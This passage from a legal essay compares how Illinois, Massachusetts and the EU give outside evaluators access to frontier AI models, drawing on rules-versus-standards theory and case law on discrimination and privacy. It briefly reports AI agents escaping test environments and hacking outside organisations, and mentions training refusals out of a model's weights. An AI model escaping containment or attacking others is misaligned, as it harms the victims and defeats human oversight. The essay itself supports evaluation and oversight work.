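A developer could use this principle to argue that the Commission should try the public interface first. CCIA Europe asked for such an order of preference, but the final regulation doesn't contain one. The Commission could also reply that the interface doesn't measure hidden capabilities, so it isn't a less burdensome way of measuring them.

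The developer has one argument from the regulation's text. The second paragraph on access uses "appropriate", but the fourth requires access to the elements of the model that are "necessary" for the evaluation's objectives. The developer would say "necessary" should prevail because it is stricter. The Commission would say the second paragraph determines what it may request, and the fourth only how the developer must comply.

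Even if the company has no helpful-only version and no clear duty to make one, the Commission can request the weights, and an expert with sufficient access to them could train the refusals away. The company might then prefer to supply a helpful-only version under controlled conditions.

### Can the developer refuse on security grounds?

Someone who stole an evaluator's login could get a helpful-only model to answer dangerous questions that the public version refuses, so a developer has reason to be cautious. The three texts treat that reason differently.

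The Illinois act lets the company "impose security protocols" on the auditor. A company might claim that its protocol is to give outsiders nothing beyond the public interface. *Ejusdem generis* would help the auditor, because the act's examples of protocols, such as limits on note-taking, all control how an auditor handles materials, and none lets the company withhold them. If a protocol could do that, the duty to give access to "all" necessary materials would mean very little.

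But a company can make access almost useless without withholding anything, for example by allowing only an hour at a supervised terminal. The Illinois auditor could object that such a limit didn't protect security, or that it defeated the clause's purpose. The act doesn't expressly require protocols to be reasonable, so the auditor would be asking the judge to read in a requirement that Massachusetts lawmakers put in writing.

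The auditor may also have already accepted the limits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises companies to start developing protocols and including them in auditor agreements well before audits begin. An auditor who has signed such an agreement would struggle to argue later that its terms are unlawful.

In Massachusetts, a judge could weigh the security a restriction adds against the testing it prevents. Requiring the evaluator to work on the company's premises, with vetted staff and no way to copy the model, would probably be reasonable. Offering only the public interface would probably be unreasonable if on-site testing could address the same danger.

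The EU regulation gives developers no similar permission, and it bans constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation. A developer could presumably require evaluators to log in with a security key, but could not impose a query limit that prevented them from finishing. The regulation puts much of the responsibility for security on the experts, who must keep information confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission must check their arrangements before appointing them.

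The Commission might even argue that trained refusals are a technical constraint on the evaluation. The developer would reply that they are part of the model. That reply is plausible for refusals built into the weights, but weaker for a separate filter that screens questions before they reach the model, because the developer could switch off the filter without altering the model.

### Who could bring the dispute, and how quickly?

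An Illinois auditor can't sue under the act, which expressly creates no private right of action. Only the state's attorney general can bring a civil action for penalties. The act preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so an auditor whose contract promised access to the model could sue for breach. That claim would depend on terms the company had helped to write.

Even the attorney general would have an awkward case. The act lists the failures that carry a penalty, and denying an auditor access is not among them. Unlike the access clause, this list has no "including, but not limited to", so *expressio unius* would favour the company. The attorney general's best option is to seek the penalty for failing to have an independent audit "as required by" the audit subsection. If that subsection requires access and the company refused it, the required audit arguably never took place.

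The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need an audit. The penalty section doesn't mention court orders to provide access. The act also doesn't set a timetable for disputes, and a contested lawsuit could easily outlast the year the audit covers.

An auditor would first have to tell the attorney general about the refusal. The act protects certain employees who report violations, but outside auditors don't appear to be among them, and the company may impose confidentiality requirements. The attorney general still receives a redacted copy of the audit report, and might learn of the refusal from its account of the information reviewed.

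The Massachusetts access clauses don't give the evaluator a way to challenge a refusal or name anyone to decide one. The bill's penalties don't expressly cover refusing access or failing to arrange an evaluation, so the attorney general would have even weaker grounds to act than in Illinois. Publicity might be the more useful remedy. The evaluator publishes its own report, subject to limited redactions, and must describe its methods and the information it reviewed. A reader could therefore learn, without waiting for a court ruling, that the company refused to provide a helpful-only model.

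If the bill passes unchanged, such a refusal could also come sooner than one in Illinois. The Massachusetts Senate set the evaluation duty to begin on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The next evaluation would then be due before most lawsuits could end.

In the EU, the Commission can act without first getting a judge's approval. A developer can ask for more time to provide access if it gives its reasons before the deadline. Before fining a developer for refusing access, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

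The developer can challenge the access decision in the EU's General Court, normally within about two months. Filing a challenge doesn't suspend the deadline for giving access unless the court orders it. A comparable challenge succeeded in 2016, when the Court of Justice annulled a request for information that the Commission had sent to the cement maker HeidelbergCement in 2011, because the Commission had not explained clearly enough what it was investigating. That case arose under competition law, but a vague access decision would have a similar weakness, since nobody can judge whether access suits an objective that the Commission hasn't properly described.

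An expert appointed by the Commission can tell it about any resistance, but an evaluator working privately for the developer can't make the Commission request anything. Companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge a complaint about the model's provider, and if the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear their views before closing the case.

#### A possible first test

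The Commission may soon have reason to use these powers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. The AI Office then sent both companies requests for information. It had judged the documents they provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

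Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If those replies are inadequate, the Commission could order an evaluation of the models to check compliance. It can request access to the models for an evaluation before or after opening formal proceedings.

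Before any argument about what access is "appropriate", the companies may object that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the act reaches that far. A court's first case could therefore be about whether the act covers the tests, and leave undecided what access an evaluator should get.

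## When does legal theory favour a rule, and when a standard?

Lawmakers who write a rule work out in advance what it requires, while those who write a standard leave that work for later. Legal economists compare the costs of the two approaches.

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, argued that more precise laws cost more to write but save money in later disputes, so lawmakers should add detail until the next addition would cost more than it saves. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between rules and standards as a question of timing and compared their costs at three stages.

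At the first stage, lawmakers write the law. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers must study the subject, imagine the cases that might arise and agree on what to do about each one. At the second stage, people try to find out what the law requires of them. This is more expensive under a standard, because they may have to pay a lawyer to predict how a judge will interpret it. At the third stage, an official or judge applies the law to what somebody did. This also takes more work under a standard, because the two sides argue over its meaning as well as over the facts.

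Lawmakers pay for the first stage once, while people pay for the other two whenever the law comes up, so which form is cheaper depends largely on how often the law is used. It makes sense for a town to study a road before choosing a speed limit, because thousands of people will drive on it every day. It doesn't make sense to work out in advance who pays if a circus elephant escapes onto the road, because a judge can decide that if it ever happens.

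Kaplow also expects rules to affect behaviour more than standards do, because more people will learn what the law requires, and act accordingly, when it is easy to find out.

A rule is the cheaper choice when:

**extra cost of drafting the rule < n × saving per use**

Here n is the number of times people will use the law before it needs replacing. The saving per use includes what the rule saves in applying the law and in errors, meaning cases where the law produces the wrong result. The saving on errors can be negative, because a rule sometimes causes more errors than a standard.

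### A worked example

Suppose six developers must each have an evaluation every 120 days, the interval in the Massachusetts bill, which makes about 18 evaluations a year. The number of developers and the dollar figures in this example are invented. Writing a detailed list of what developers must hand over costs $2.5 million more than writing an open clause, because lawmakers need technical research and have to agree on every item. The list saves $120,000 per evaluation in legal fees, negotiation and delay.

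At a saving of $120,000 per engagement, the list recoups the $2.5 million after about 21 engagements, or about 14 months at 18 engagements a year. If new kinds of model make the list useless after one year, it will have saved only $2.16 million, and the open clause would have been cheaper. If the list stays useful for two years, it saves $4.32 million and is much cheaper than the open clause.

The result depends heavily on how often people use the list. Illinois requires one audit per developer a year, so the same six developers would need three and a half years to reach 21 audits. A list for auditors would have to last much longer to be worth writing, although records of who approved a release may change more slowly than models do. Massachusetts would let a company divide an evaluation among several evaluators. If three evaluators each negotiated separately at the same cost, the list would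 break even in under five months.

A list is also easier to justify when it is cheap to update. If an agency could keep the list current for $500,000 a year, then from the second year the list would save more than four times its maintenance cost. Updates would probably cost more if a legislature had to pass a new act for every change, and evaluators would have to work with the outdated list until each act passed.

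### Errors and fit

The calculation above assumes that the list and the open clause produce equally harmful errors. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) shows why they might not. Diver breaks precision into three qualities. A law is transparent if its words have a clear, widely accepted meaning. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much effort (this is unrelated to access to models). It is congruent if it produces the results its authors wanted.

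Diver's example is a law about when airline pilots must retire. "No one may fly after their sixtieth birthday" is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and might leave a dangerous 58-year-old in the cockpit. "No one may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" matches what the lawmaker wants, but people will disagree about what it means. A set of tables combining age, eyesight, blood pressure, experience and other measurements might be both clear and accurate, but it would be hard to use. Improving clarity, accuracy or ease of use tends to damage one of the other two.

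An access duty has much the same three options.

| Draft | Transparent | Easy to apply | Congruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Provide the model weights" | Mostly, apart from doubts about classifiers and saved checkpoints | Yes | No: too much for some evaluators and too little for others |
| "Provide all materials reasonably necessary" | No | Short, but someone must work out what each test needs | On paper, but in practice it depends on who interprets it |
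| A schedule matching items to each type of evaluation | Yes, if it defines its terms | No: long and technical | Yes, until a new type of model or test appears |

Lawyers call the errors in the first draft over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, traces them to how rules work. A rule rests on a generalisation, such as "older pilots are more dangerous", and officials must follow the rule even in cases where the generalisation is false. If they could ignore it whenever it gave a bad result, they would not be following a rule.

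A standard can make both kinds of error too. Diver notes that a vague law is easy to misinterpret, so lawmakers who choose precision may only replace mistakes in applying the law with mistakes in writing it. Kaplow adds that critics of rules often compare a simple rule with a complicated standard. A detailed rule could require a helpful-only model for a test of dangerous capabilities and approval records for an audit. It would take more work to write than "provide the model weights", but it would fit both tasks much better.

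Diver doubts that adding examples to a standard makes it much clearer. If the law judges "unreasonable risk" by "taking into consideration" a pilot's age, alertness and skill, nobody knows how much each factor counts. This criticism applies less to the access clauses in Illinois and Massachusetts, because their examples are things the company must hand over, so nobody has to weigh them against each other.

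Technical terms such as "grey-box access" can make a law look more transparent than it is. Diver suggests testing for this by giving people hypothetical cases and seeing how often they agree about what the law requires. Before choosing the words, a drafter could run this test on evaluators and developers' lawyers with a dozen access requests. This would cost far less than a lawsuit.

#### Adding errors to the calculation

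Suppose the public loses $1 million on average when an evaluator lacks something essential, because the evaluator may miss a danger. If the list leaves out something essential in one engagement out of ten, its errors cost $100,000 per engagement. If developers working under the open clause withhold something essential in one engagement out of twenty, the clause's errors cost $50,000 per engagement. This $50,000 difference reduces the list's saving from $120,000 to $70,000 per engagement, and a list that lasts two years barely pays for itself.

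If developers withhold something essential in one engagement out of five, the open clause's errors cost $200,000. The list then saves $220,000 per engagement, so it would be worth writing even if it lasted only a year.

| Which form causes costlier errors | List's saving per engagement | Engagements to break even | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $120,000 | 21 | 14 months |
| The list | $70,000 | 36 | 24 months |
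| The open clause | $220,000 | 12 | 8 months |

The choice between a rule and a standard depends on whether lawmakers forget essential items more often than developers withhold them. Nobody can answer that from theory, because it depends partly on how quickly lists go out of date and partly on what developers agree to hand over.

### What if nobody interprets the standard?

Kaplow assumes that an adjudicator, usually a judge or an official, eventually gives a standard its content. People obey the standard by predicting what the adjudicator will decide. The adjudicator's decision may then serve as a precedent, and the standard starts to work like a rule. For this reason, Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) considers precedent alongside the original choice between a rule and a standard.

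Precedents make standards cheaper over time. In the worked example, suppose that after ten engagements a court settles most of what "reasonably necessary" means. Negotiations then become easier, and the list saves only $30,000 per engagement instead of $120,000. Even over two years it saves just $1.98 million, which is less than it cost to write, so the open clause is the better choice. If no court ever rules, the list saves the full $4.32 million. The economic case for a list is therefore stronger when nobody is likely to interpret the open phrase.

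Without an adjudicator, a developer will also ask what happens if it refuses access, because it has little reason to ask what "reasonably necessary" means. If a company in Illinois thinks there is a 5% chance of paying the maximum $1 million penalty for a first violation, a refusal costs it $50,000 on average, apart from any damage to its reputation. It will probably care more about the risk that someone steals its model. The clause then matters mainly as something to cite in a negotiation, and what other companies provide may determine how much access evaluators get.

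A list, like an open standard, needs someone to enforce it. But an outsider can more easily see that a company has refused a listed item, and an attorney general could prove it without calling experts to argue about what was necessary. A list is therefore more useful than an open standard when enforcement is weak, though not if refusing carries no penalty.

In the EU, the Commission fills in the details the standard leaves open each time it requests access. Officials have to repeat this work for every request, but they only have to consider the model and questions that request covers.

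Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that computers are reducing the disadvantage of standards by making it easier to search the law and predict how a court will apply them. Its example is Montana, which in the 1990s replaced its speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck down this duty as too vague, in the case of a man who had driven at 85 miles an hour. Better software might have helped him predict what speed a court would accept. But such software needs earlier decisions to learn from, and no court has interpreted an AI access clause.

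Even when a court rules, the case may be a poor guide to others. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin discusses Schauer's argument that judges who make law while deciding one vivid dispute tend to think it is typical. She finds the danger real but thinks Schauer may be too hard on judge-made law. The danger is especially great for AI access because there would be so few cases. If the first one involves AI agents that escaped and hacked other organisations, the judge may decide what access is appropriate with emergencies in mind, and the ruling may fit a routine evaluation badly.

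### Do rules and standards end up alike?

Schauer argued in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that the choice between a rule and a standard matters less than lawmakers think. Officials applying a rigid rule look for ways to soften it, such as exceptions for cases where the result would be absurd, while those applying a vague standard tighten it by inventing tests, checklists and rules of thumb. After enough cases, the rule and the standard come to resemble each other. In *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005), Schauer suggested a psychological reason why officials tighten standards: people can find too much choice a burden, and they make rules for themselves to escape it.

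A higher authority sometimes stops a standard from turning into a rule. American police need "probable cause" to search a car, and Florida's supreme court held that a drug-sniffing dog's alert could supply it only if the prosecution produced certain evidence, including records of the dog's performance in the field. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this checklist because probable cause is supposed to depend on all the circumstances. Coenen's *Rules Against Rulification* (2014) found that the Court has forbidden lower courts to turn its standards into rules in several areas of law.

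Rules become less rigid for a different reason. *Presumptive Positivism and Trivial Cases* (1991) quotes Schauer as saying that legal rules have "presumptive but not conclusive force". A judge starts from the rule and usually follows it, but may set it aside if the result conflicts badly enough with some other social norm.

Schauer's theory probably applies only weakly to AI access so far. Convergence depends on officials applying the same words many times, and 18 engagements a year would give them little practice even if every one led to a dispute. Developers and evaluators could form habits without any official, but a developer would have more influence over those habits than a judge would allow.

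Even if a list and an open clause eventually led to similar access, the choice between them would still matter because it determines who has to make the argument. Under a list, a developer who wants to withhold the helpful-only model has to ask for an exception, whereas under an open clause, an evaluator who wants the model has to show that it is necessary. Whoever has to make the argument also bears the delay, and an evaluator who spends 15 of 20 business days arguing has only five left for testing.

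### Who gets the discretion?

A vague law gives power to whoever interprets it. Gavison (1991), in *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*, agrees with Schauer that an important function of rules is to limit powers and divide responsibility. A judge who must apply a fixed speed limit can't punish drivers for looking suspicious, but also can't excuse someone rushing a patient to hospital. In 1992, the constitutional scholar Kathleen Sullivan described the choice between rules and standards as weighing the danger of biased officials against the danger of crude rules.

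Kennedy (1976) argued in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* that disputes about the form of law are part of a larger moral and political conflict. He associated rules with individualism, the view that people may pursue their own interests as long as they stay within clear limits, and standards with altruism, which requires people to give some weight to others' interests. If a rule listed five items to share, a developer could hand over all five and not mention a log that would change the evaluator's conclusions. This would be harder to defend under a standard that required the developer to provide whatever the evaluation reasonably needed.

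This pairing doesn't always hold. A developer that wants to share very little might prefer an open standard because it expects to win the negotiation, while an evaluator with little bargaining power might want a strict list. The usual argument about discretion assumes that a judge or official interprets the standard, so rules protect citizens from the state. In Illinois and Massachusetts, the company interprets the access clause first, and perhaps nobody reviews its interpretation. A rule there would mainly protect evaluators and auditors from the company. In the EU, the Commission interprets "appropriate", so the usual concern about official discretion applies, and trade associations have raised it.

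Power still matters when access is defined by a list, because the argument moves to the drafting stage, where developers can lobby over every item. Evaluators may have fewer lobbyists than developers, but they only have to win the argument once, and they can do it in public.

The politics of drafting may explain why most access laws use open phrases. Diver expects legislatures and other groups to prefer vague wording, because members who disagree about the details can still vote for "reasonable". This preference is stronger if fewer people will help settle the details later. Lawmakers' preference for phrases such as "reasonably necessary" is therefore weak evidence that these phrases work well. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies operate, has generally urged agencies, including those that handle immigration and parole, to be more precise.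 In a report for the conference, Diver took the more qualified view that the right degree of precision varies from rule to rule.

### Which facts about AI access matter most?

The small number of developers seems at first to favour standards. Diver studied the penalty rules of four US agencies and found the clearest ones at the mine-safety agency, which had the most cases. Eighteen evaluations a year is a tiny caseload by comparison, so lawmakers would put a lot of work into a long list of rules that applied to few cases.

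But a standard is also easier to manipulate when there are only a few large companies. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator that sets a requirement after seeing what companies have already done. If there are many small companies, none can influence the requirement much, and the regulator learns from their behaviour how expensive compliance is. A single large company, however, can deliberately do too little, making a strict requirement too expensive to impose later.

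Suppose a developer could build a secure facility for white-box testing for $10 million while setting up its systems, or add one later for $30 million. The facility is worth $20 million to the public (these figures are invented too). Under a standard, the developer waits. By the time the regulator considers the matter, the facility would cost more than it is worth, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits won't demand it. Under a rule announced at the start, the developer builds the facility for $10 million. The model optimistically assumes that the regulator always enforces its rules, but it shows why developers might never make expensive preparations that are left to a later negotiation.

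Fast change favours a standard. Kotowski and colleagues find that the more uncertain a regulator is about compliance costs, the more it can gain by waiting to see what companies do. A drafter who can't predict which model versions and records will exist in three years will also make more mistakes when listing what evaluators may access. But some parts of an access duty, such as a right to interview staff, don't depend much on how the next model works.

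High stakes make the cost of drafting less important. Suppose one form of access duty misses a catastrophic danger in one more engagement per thousand than the other, and the catastrophe would cost $1 billion. The extra errors cost an average of $1 million per engagement, far more than the $120,000 saved on lawyers and delay. Lawmakers could then justify drafting a careful list even if people used it only a few times, or requiring a long negotiation if a list was likely to miss something. High stakes also make over-inclusion more dangerous, because a duty to send weights to evaluators who don't need them creates more chances for theft. Diver expects flexible or intricate laws where errors are very costly, which is a reason to avoid a short, crude list such as "weights, data and architecture".

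Unequal information can favour either a rule or a standard. The developer knows which versions and records it has and how much it would cost to share them, while the drafter mostly doesn't. This favours a standard if someone independent can question the developer before deciding, as the Commission can. It favours a rule if the developer decides, because it can describe whatever it is hiding as unnecessary. Diver expects precise rules for violations that are easy to conceal, such as overfishing. Withholding a log that no outsider knows about is at least as easy to conceal.

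The closest comparison in Diver's article is with government inspections. US agencies usually keep their internal enforcement policies vague, and courts seldom object. But the Supreme Court has required most agencies to have fairly clear policies for inspections, which show inspectors what to examine and companies what to make available. Inspectors also work far from their supervisors, so written instructions have to replace close management. Evaluators and auditors are in a similar position, except that many work for private organisations and can't threaten a company with a fine.

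## What happens to an open term when nobody litigates it?

If no court interprets "reasonably necessary" or "appropriate", the access companies usually provide may come to count as what the law requires. Something like this happened with American laws against discrimination at work, and researchers have measured part of the effect.

### How employers shaped discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, but it doesn't define discrimination. The sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman studied for decades how employers filled this gap. In *Working Law* (2016), she used the term "legal endogeneity" for the way organisations help to produce the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

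When a law is vague, employers ask personnel managers, lawyers and consultants what it requires. These advisers recommend things that an outsider can see, such as a written policy, a diversity officer, a training course or a complaints procedure. The advice spreads between companies through professional associations and journals. In a review of *Working Law*, Seron (2018) counts insurers among the advisers because they sold employers cover against claims. All of them had a reason to make the law sound frightening, since frightened employers bought more help.

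Once a company has a complaints procedure, its staff are the first to apply the law. They tend to treat a discrimination complaint as a personality clash or bad management, and to look for a solution that keeps the office running. Employees and their lawyers come to see the procedure as what the law requires, so some of them drop claims. Later, judges begin to mention the procedure in their opinions, then treat it as relevant to whether the employer discriminated, and eventually accept its existence as evidence that the employer did not.

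Waldman (2020) recounts in *Privacy Law's False Promise* how procedures for sexual harassment complaints went through the whole sequence. Title VII itself doesn't mention such procedures. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that merely having a procedure did not protect the bank, but suggested that a better one might have helped. In two 1998 cases, the Court turned this suggestion into a formal defence, which requires an employer to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure.

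An AI developer could respond to an access duty in the same way. It might publish a policy on outside testing, appoint a contact person and open a supervised reading room. A regulator could easily check that all three existed and still not know whether the evaluator had seen the logs it needed.

### Counting deference in court opinions

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last stage of the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data and describes how the researchers collected them. They searched the legal database Westlaw and found 34,578 opinions from district courts, where federal cases begin, and 16,604 from circuit courts, which hear appeals. They put each group in date order and took every fiftieth opinion, moving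 on to the next one if it didn't decide the merits of a discrimination claim.

Law students with at least 100 hours of training then read the opinions, looking for 45 types of policy, office or procedure, which the researchers call structures. For each structure, they recorded whether the judge mentioned it, treated it as relevant, or deferred to it. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge used the structure as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

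*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) is a clear example. The company's harassment policy directed employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The policy failed to meet guidelines from the federal agency that enforces Title VII, but the judge dismissed these as non-binding, wrote that "any reasonable policy will do", and ruled for the company.

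Judges didn't always defer to employers. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court read the rule, found that promoting her wouldn't have broken it, noted that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled in her favor.

In the district courts, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the circuit courts, it appeared in no opinions before 1980 and in almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Part of this rise may be because more employers had structures to point to. But the researchers also counted cautiously, classifying judges as not deferring if they took even a minimal look at a structure's quality.

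Employees lost more often when judges deferred to their employers' structures. After controlling for the type of case, the employee's characteristics and several other factors, Krieger and colleagues estimate a coefficient of −1.10 for each structure a judge deferred to, which multiplies the employee's odds of winning anything by e<sup>−1.10</sup>, or about 0.33. Employees won at least something in 43% of the opinions. Starting from that chance, one structure accepted without scrutiny would lower an employee's chance of winning to about 20%. A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate lowered the odds only slightly more.

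These figures don't prove that deference caused the defeats. A judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the policy to make the opinion look stronger. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole link between deference and defeat, because the link held when they compared opinions by the same judge and was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees. They also coded only whether judges checked the structures, not whether the structures worked.

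Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's motives. Evaluators and auditors could easily be in the same position, since they have little power over the company and a judge can't see a record the company never disclosed.

#### What the theory leaves open

Judges appear only at the end of Edelman's sequence, and companies had built most of the structures long before any court approved them. An open term that nobody litigates can still go through all the earlier stages, but no judge gets the chance to reject the result, as the court did in *McDowell*.

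Settlements can distort the law too. Dobbin explains in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* that employers quickly settled cases that might have set a precedent for workers and fought those that might set one for companies. An AI developer could easily do the same. If an auditor seemed likely to win access to board minutes, the company could hand them over in confidence, and the next auditor would have to argue for access again.

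The theory is weaker at predicting when visible structures will fail. In another review of *Working Law*, Hetzler (2018) points out that Edelman accepts that these structures sometimes work but doesn't explain when or why. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) also argues that handing a law over to managers isn't always harmful.

Research that Krieger and colleagues cite partly answers this question. Many of the most common measures, including diversity training and networking programmes, did little for women and minorities. But compliance agreements that set goals and timetables for federal contractors' hiring and promotion did increase the number of women and minority managers. Everyone could check whether a contractor had met its numbers, and the government enforced them. Privacy law provides a better test of what makes the difference, because researchers have studied companies under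 similar duties and reached opposite conclusions.

### Privacy duties and what companies did with them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data "by design and by default", but leaves them to work out what this means for an app or a database. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy staff and vendors of compliance software, attended their conferences, and read their trade journals. He concluded that training sessions, audits and paper trails were taking the place of actual protection in privacy law, as they had in discrimination law.

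The GDPR, for example, requires safeguards to match the risk to users. One industry article mentioned this requirement but was mostly about how companies could use risk assessments to reduce their own exposure to fines. Staff who read such articles may care about privacy, but they learn to think of risk as risk to the company.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, law and technology scholars at Berkeley, reached a more hopeful conclusion about open duties. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed American chief privacy officers whom others in the industry had identified as leaders. These officers treated the legal rules as a floor and saw their job as keeping customers' trust. According to IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, the pair later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK, with scores of interviews that also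 included engineers, lawyers, campaigners and regulators.

*Privacy on the Ground* (2015) reports that corporate privacy practices were deepest in the United States and Germany, where the law was more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended to set up compliance processes without making privacy part of everyday decisions.

The two accounts differ partly because the researchers talked to different people. Waldman found in earlier work that some engineers had a much narrower idea of privacy than the privacy officers did, and often made decisions about it case by case. An officer could therefore describe an ambitious programme in good faith while the product did something else. Bamberger and Mulligan also chose American officers with strong reputations, so their companies were probably better than average.

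Both sides rely heavily on what companies and their staff say. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* argues that research based on companies' own reports may systematically understate violations. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement that many companies used to send personal data to the United States. The paper examined how more than 2,500 apps in the Spanish Google Play store responded, and found that the companies' privacy policies didn't match where their data went. This is a reason to check what access evaluators received before believing a developer's account of its access programme, but it isn't evidence that vague duties work worse than clear ones, because the apps were responding to a court ruling.

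#### Why openness worked better in some places

The United States and Germany shared more than vague law. Bamberger and Mulligan give much of the credit in the United States to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which used its broad powers actively enough that companies had to think about what it might object to next. State laws also forced companies to announce data breaches, so a failure soon became public and expensive. A privacy officer could use both facts to get money and attention from senior management.

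German law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer and made it hard to dismiss that officer for doing the job. Works councils, which employees elect, had a say over technology that could monitor staff. So German companies had people inside them who could object without risking their careers. By contrast, Krieger and colleagues describe many American equal-opportunity offices as having no real authority to change what the employer did.

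A precise law can also produce empty compliance. Waldman argues that the GDPR's requirements for records and impact assessments let companies protect themselves by producing documents. A law requiring every developer to have "a written policy on evaluator access" would be clear, and most companies would comply within weeks, perhaps by downloading a template. A rule requiring them to provide particular logs is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because the evaluator either gets the logs or doesn't.

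### How "reasonable" data security got its content

The FTC enforces a law that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices but doesn't specifically address computers. The agency used this law to develop a duty to keep customers' data reasonably secure, with little involvement from judges. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog found in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that companies settled nearly all of the agency's privacy and security cases.

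The settlements bound only the companies that signed them, but the FTC published them along with its complaints. Lawyers studied both to learn what the agency would object to, much as they study court decisions. Solove and Hartzog argue that this process gradually gave the word "reasonable" fairly specific requirements. A company that stored passwords in plain text, kept a default password or ignored a well-known type of attack could find earlier complaints about the same mistake.

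This is slow work. Waldman notes that the FTC, by its own count, brings about ten privacy cases a year. Some terms have stayed vague. For example, the agency has repeatedly accused companies of failing to give customers "adequate" notice of what their software does, but it has never defined "adequate".

Settlements are also an imperfect substitute for decisions. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC proceed against the hotel company Wyndham after hackers had broken into its computers three times. The court agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's earlier settlement orders gave little guidance on the law, because the companies that settled had admitted nothing. But it thought the published complaints did help, since they described security practices the agency considered unfair. For AI access, a regulator's published explanation of why it objected to a refusal may therefore be more useful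 guidance than the terms of the settlement.

#### An order to be reasonable

The limits of the method became clear in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). An employee of LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had installed a music-sharing program on an office computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC found the company's security inadequate and ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect the data.

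A federal appeals court refused to enforce the order. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security had been an unfair practice, but held that the order didn't tell the company what to do or stop doing. A court must be able to say what an order requires before it can punish a company for disobeying it. The judges imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had left out some precaution. The agency's expert would call the precaution necessary, LabMD's expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would help the judge decide who was right.

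*LabMD* suggests that if an American court found that a developer had withheld "reasonably necessary" materials, an order repeating those words might be unenforceable. The judge would have to name the materials, such as reasoning traces or test results, and the auditor would have to know enough about the company's records to ask for them. "Reasonable" can still be useful in a statute, because the ruling concerned an order to one company.

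The defeat led the FTC to write more precise orders. In 2020 it announced that new orders would name particular safeguards, such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training. It also tightened the rules for the outside assessors who check whether companies comply. Some earlier assessments had given little support for their conclusions, and assessors now had to identify their evidence and keep their documents for the agency. LabMD had stopped operating in 2014, years before these changes.

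### When a court rejects industry custom

A court can refuse to let an industry define what is reasonable. In March 1928 two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs in the area heard them and took shelter, but these two had no working radio receivers. The tugs' owner could point out that most tug companies didn't supply radios.

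Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing barges along an exposed coast obviously needed weather reports. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is reasonable. But he added that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must make the final decision.

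Hand went further than the case required, because he also found that the industry had no settled custom, since only some tugs carried radios. Courts also haven't followed the principle in every field. In medical negligence cases, American courts traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors normally did.

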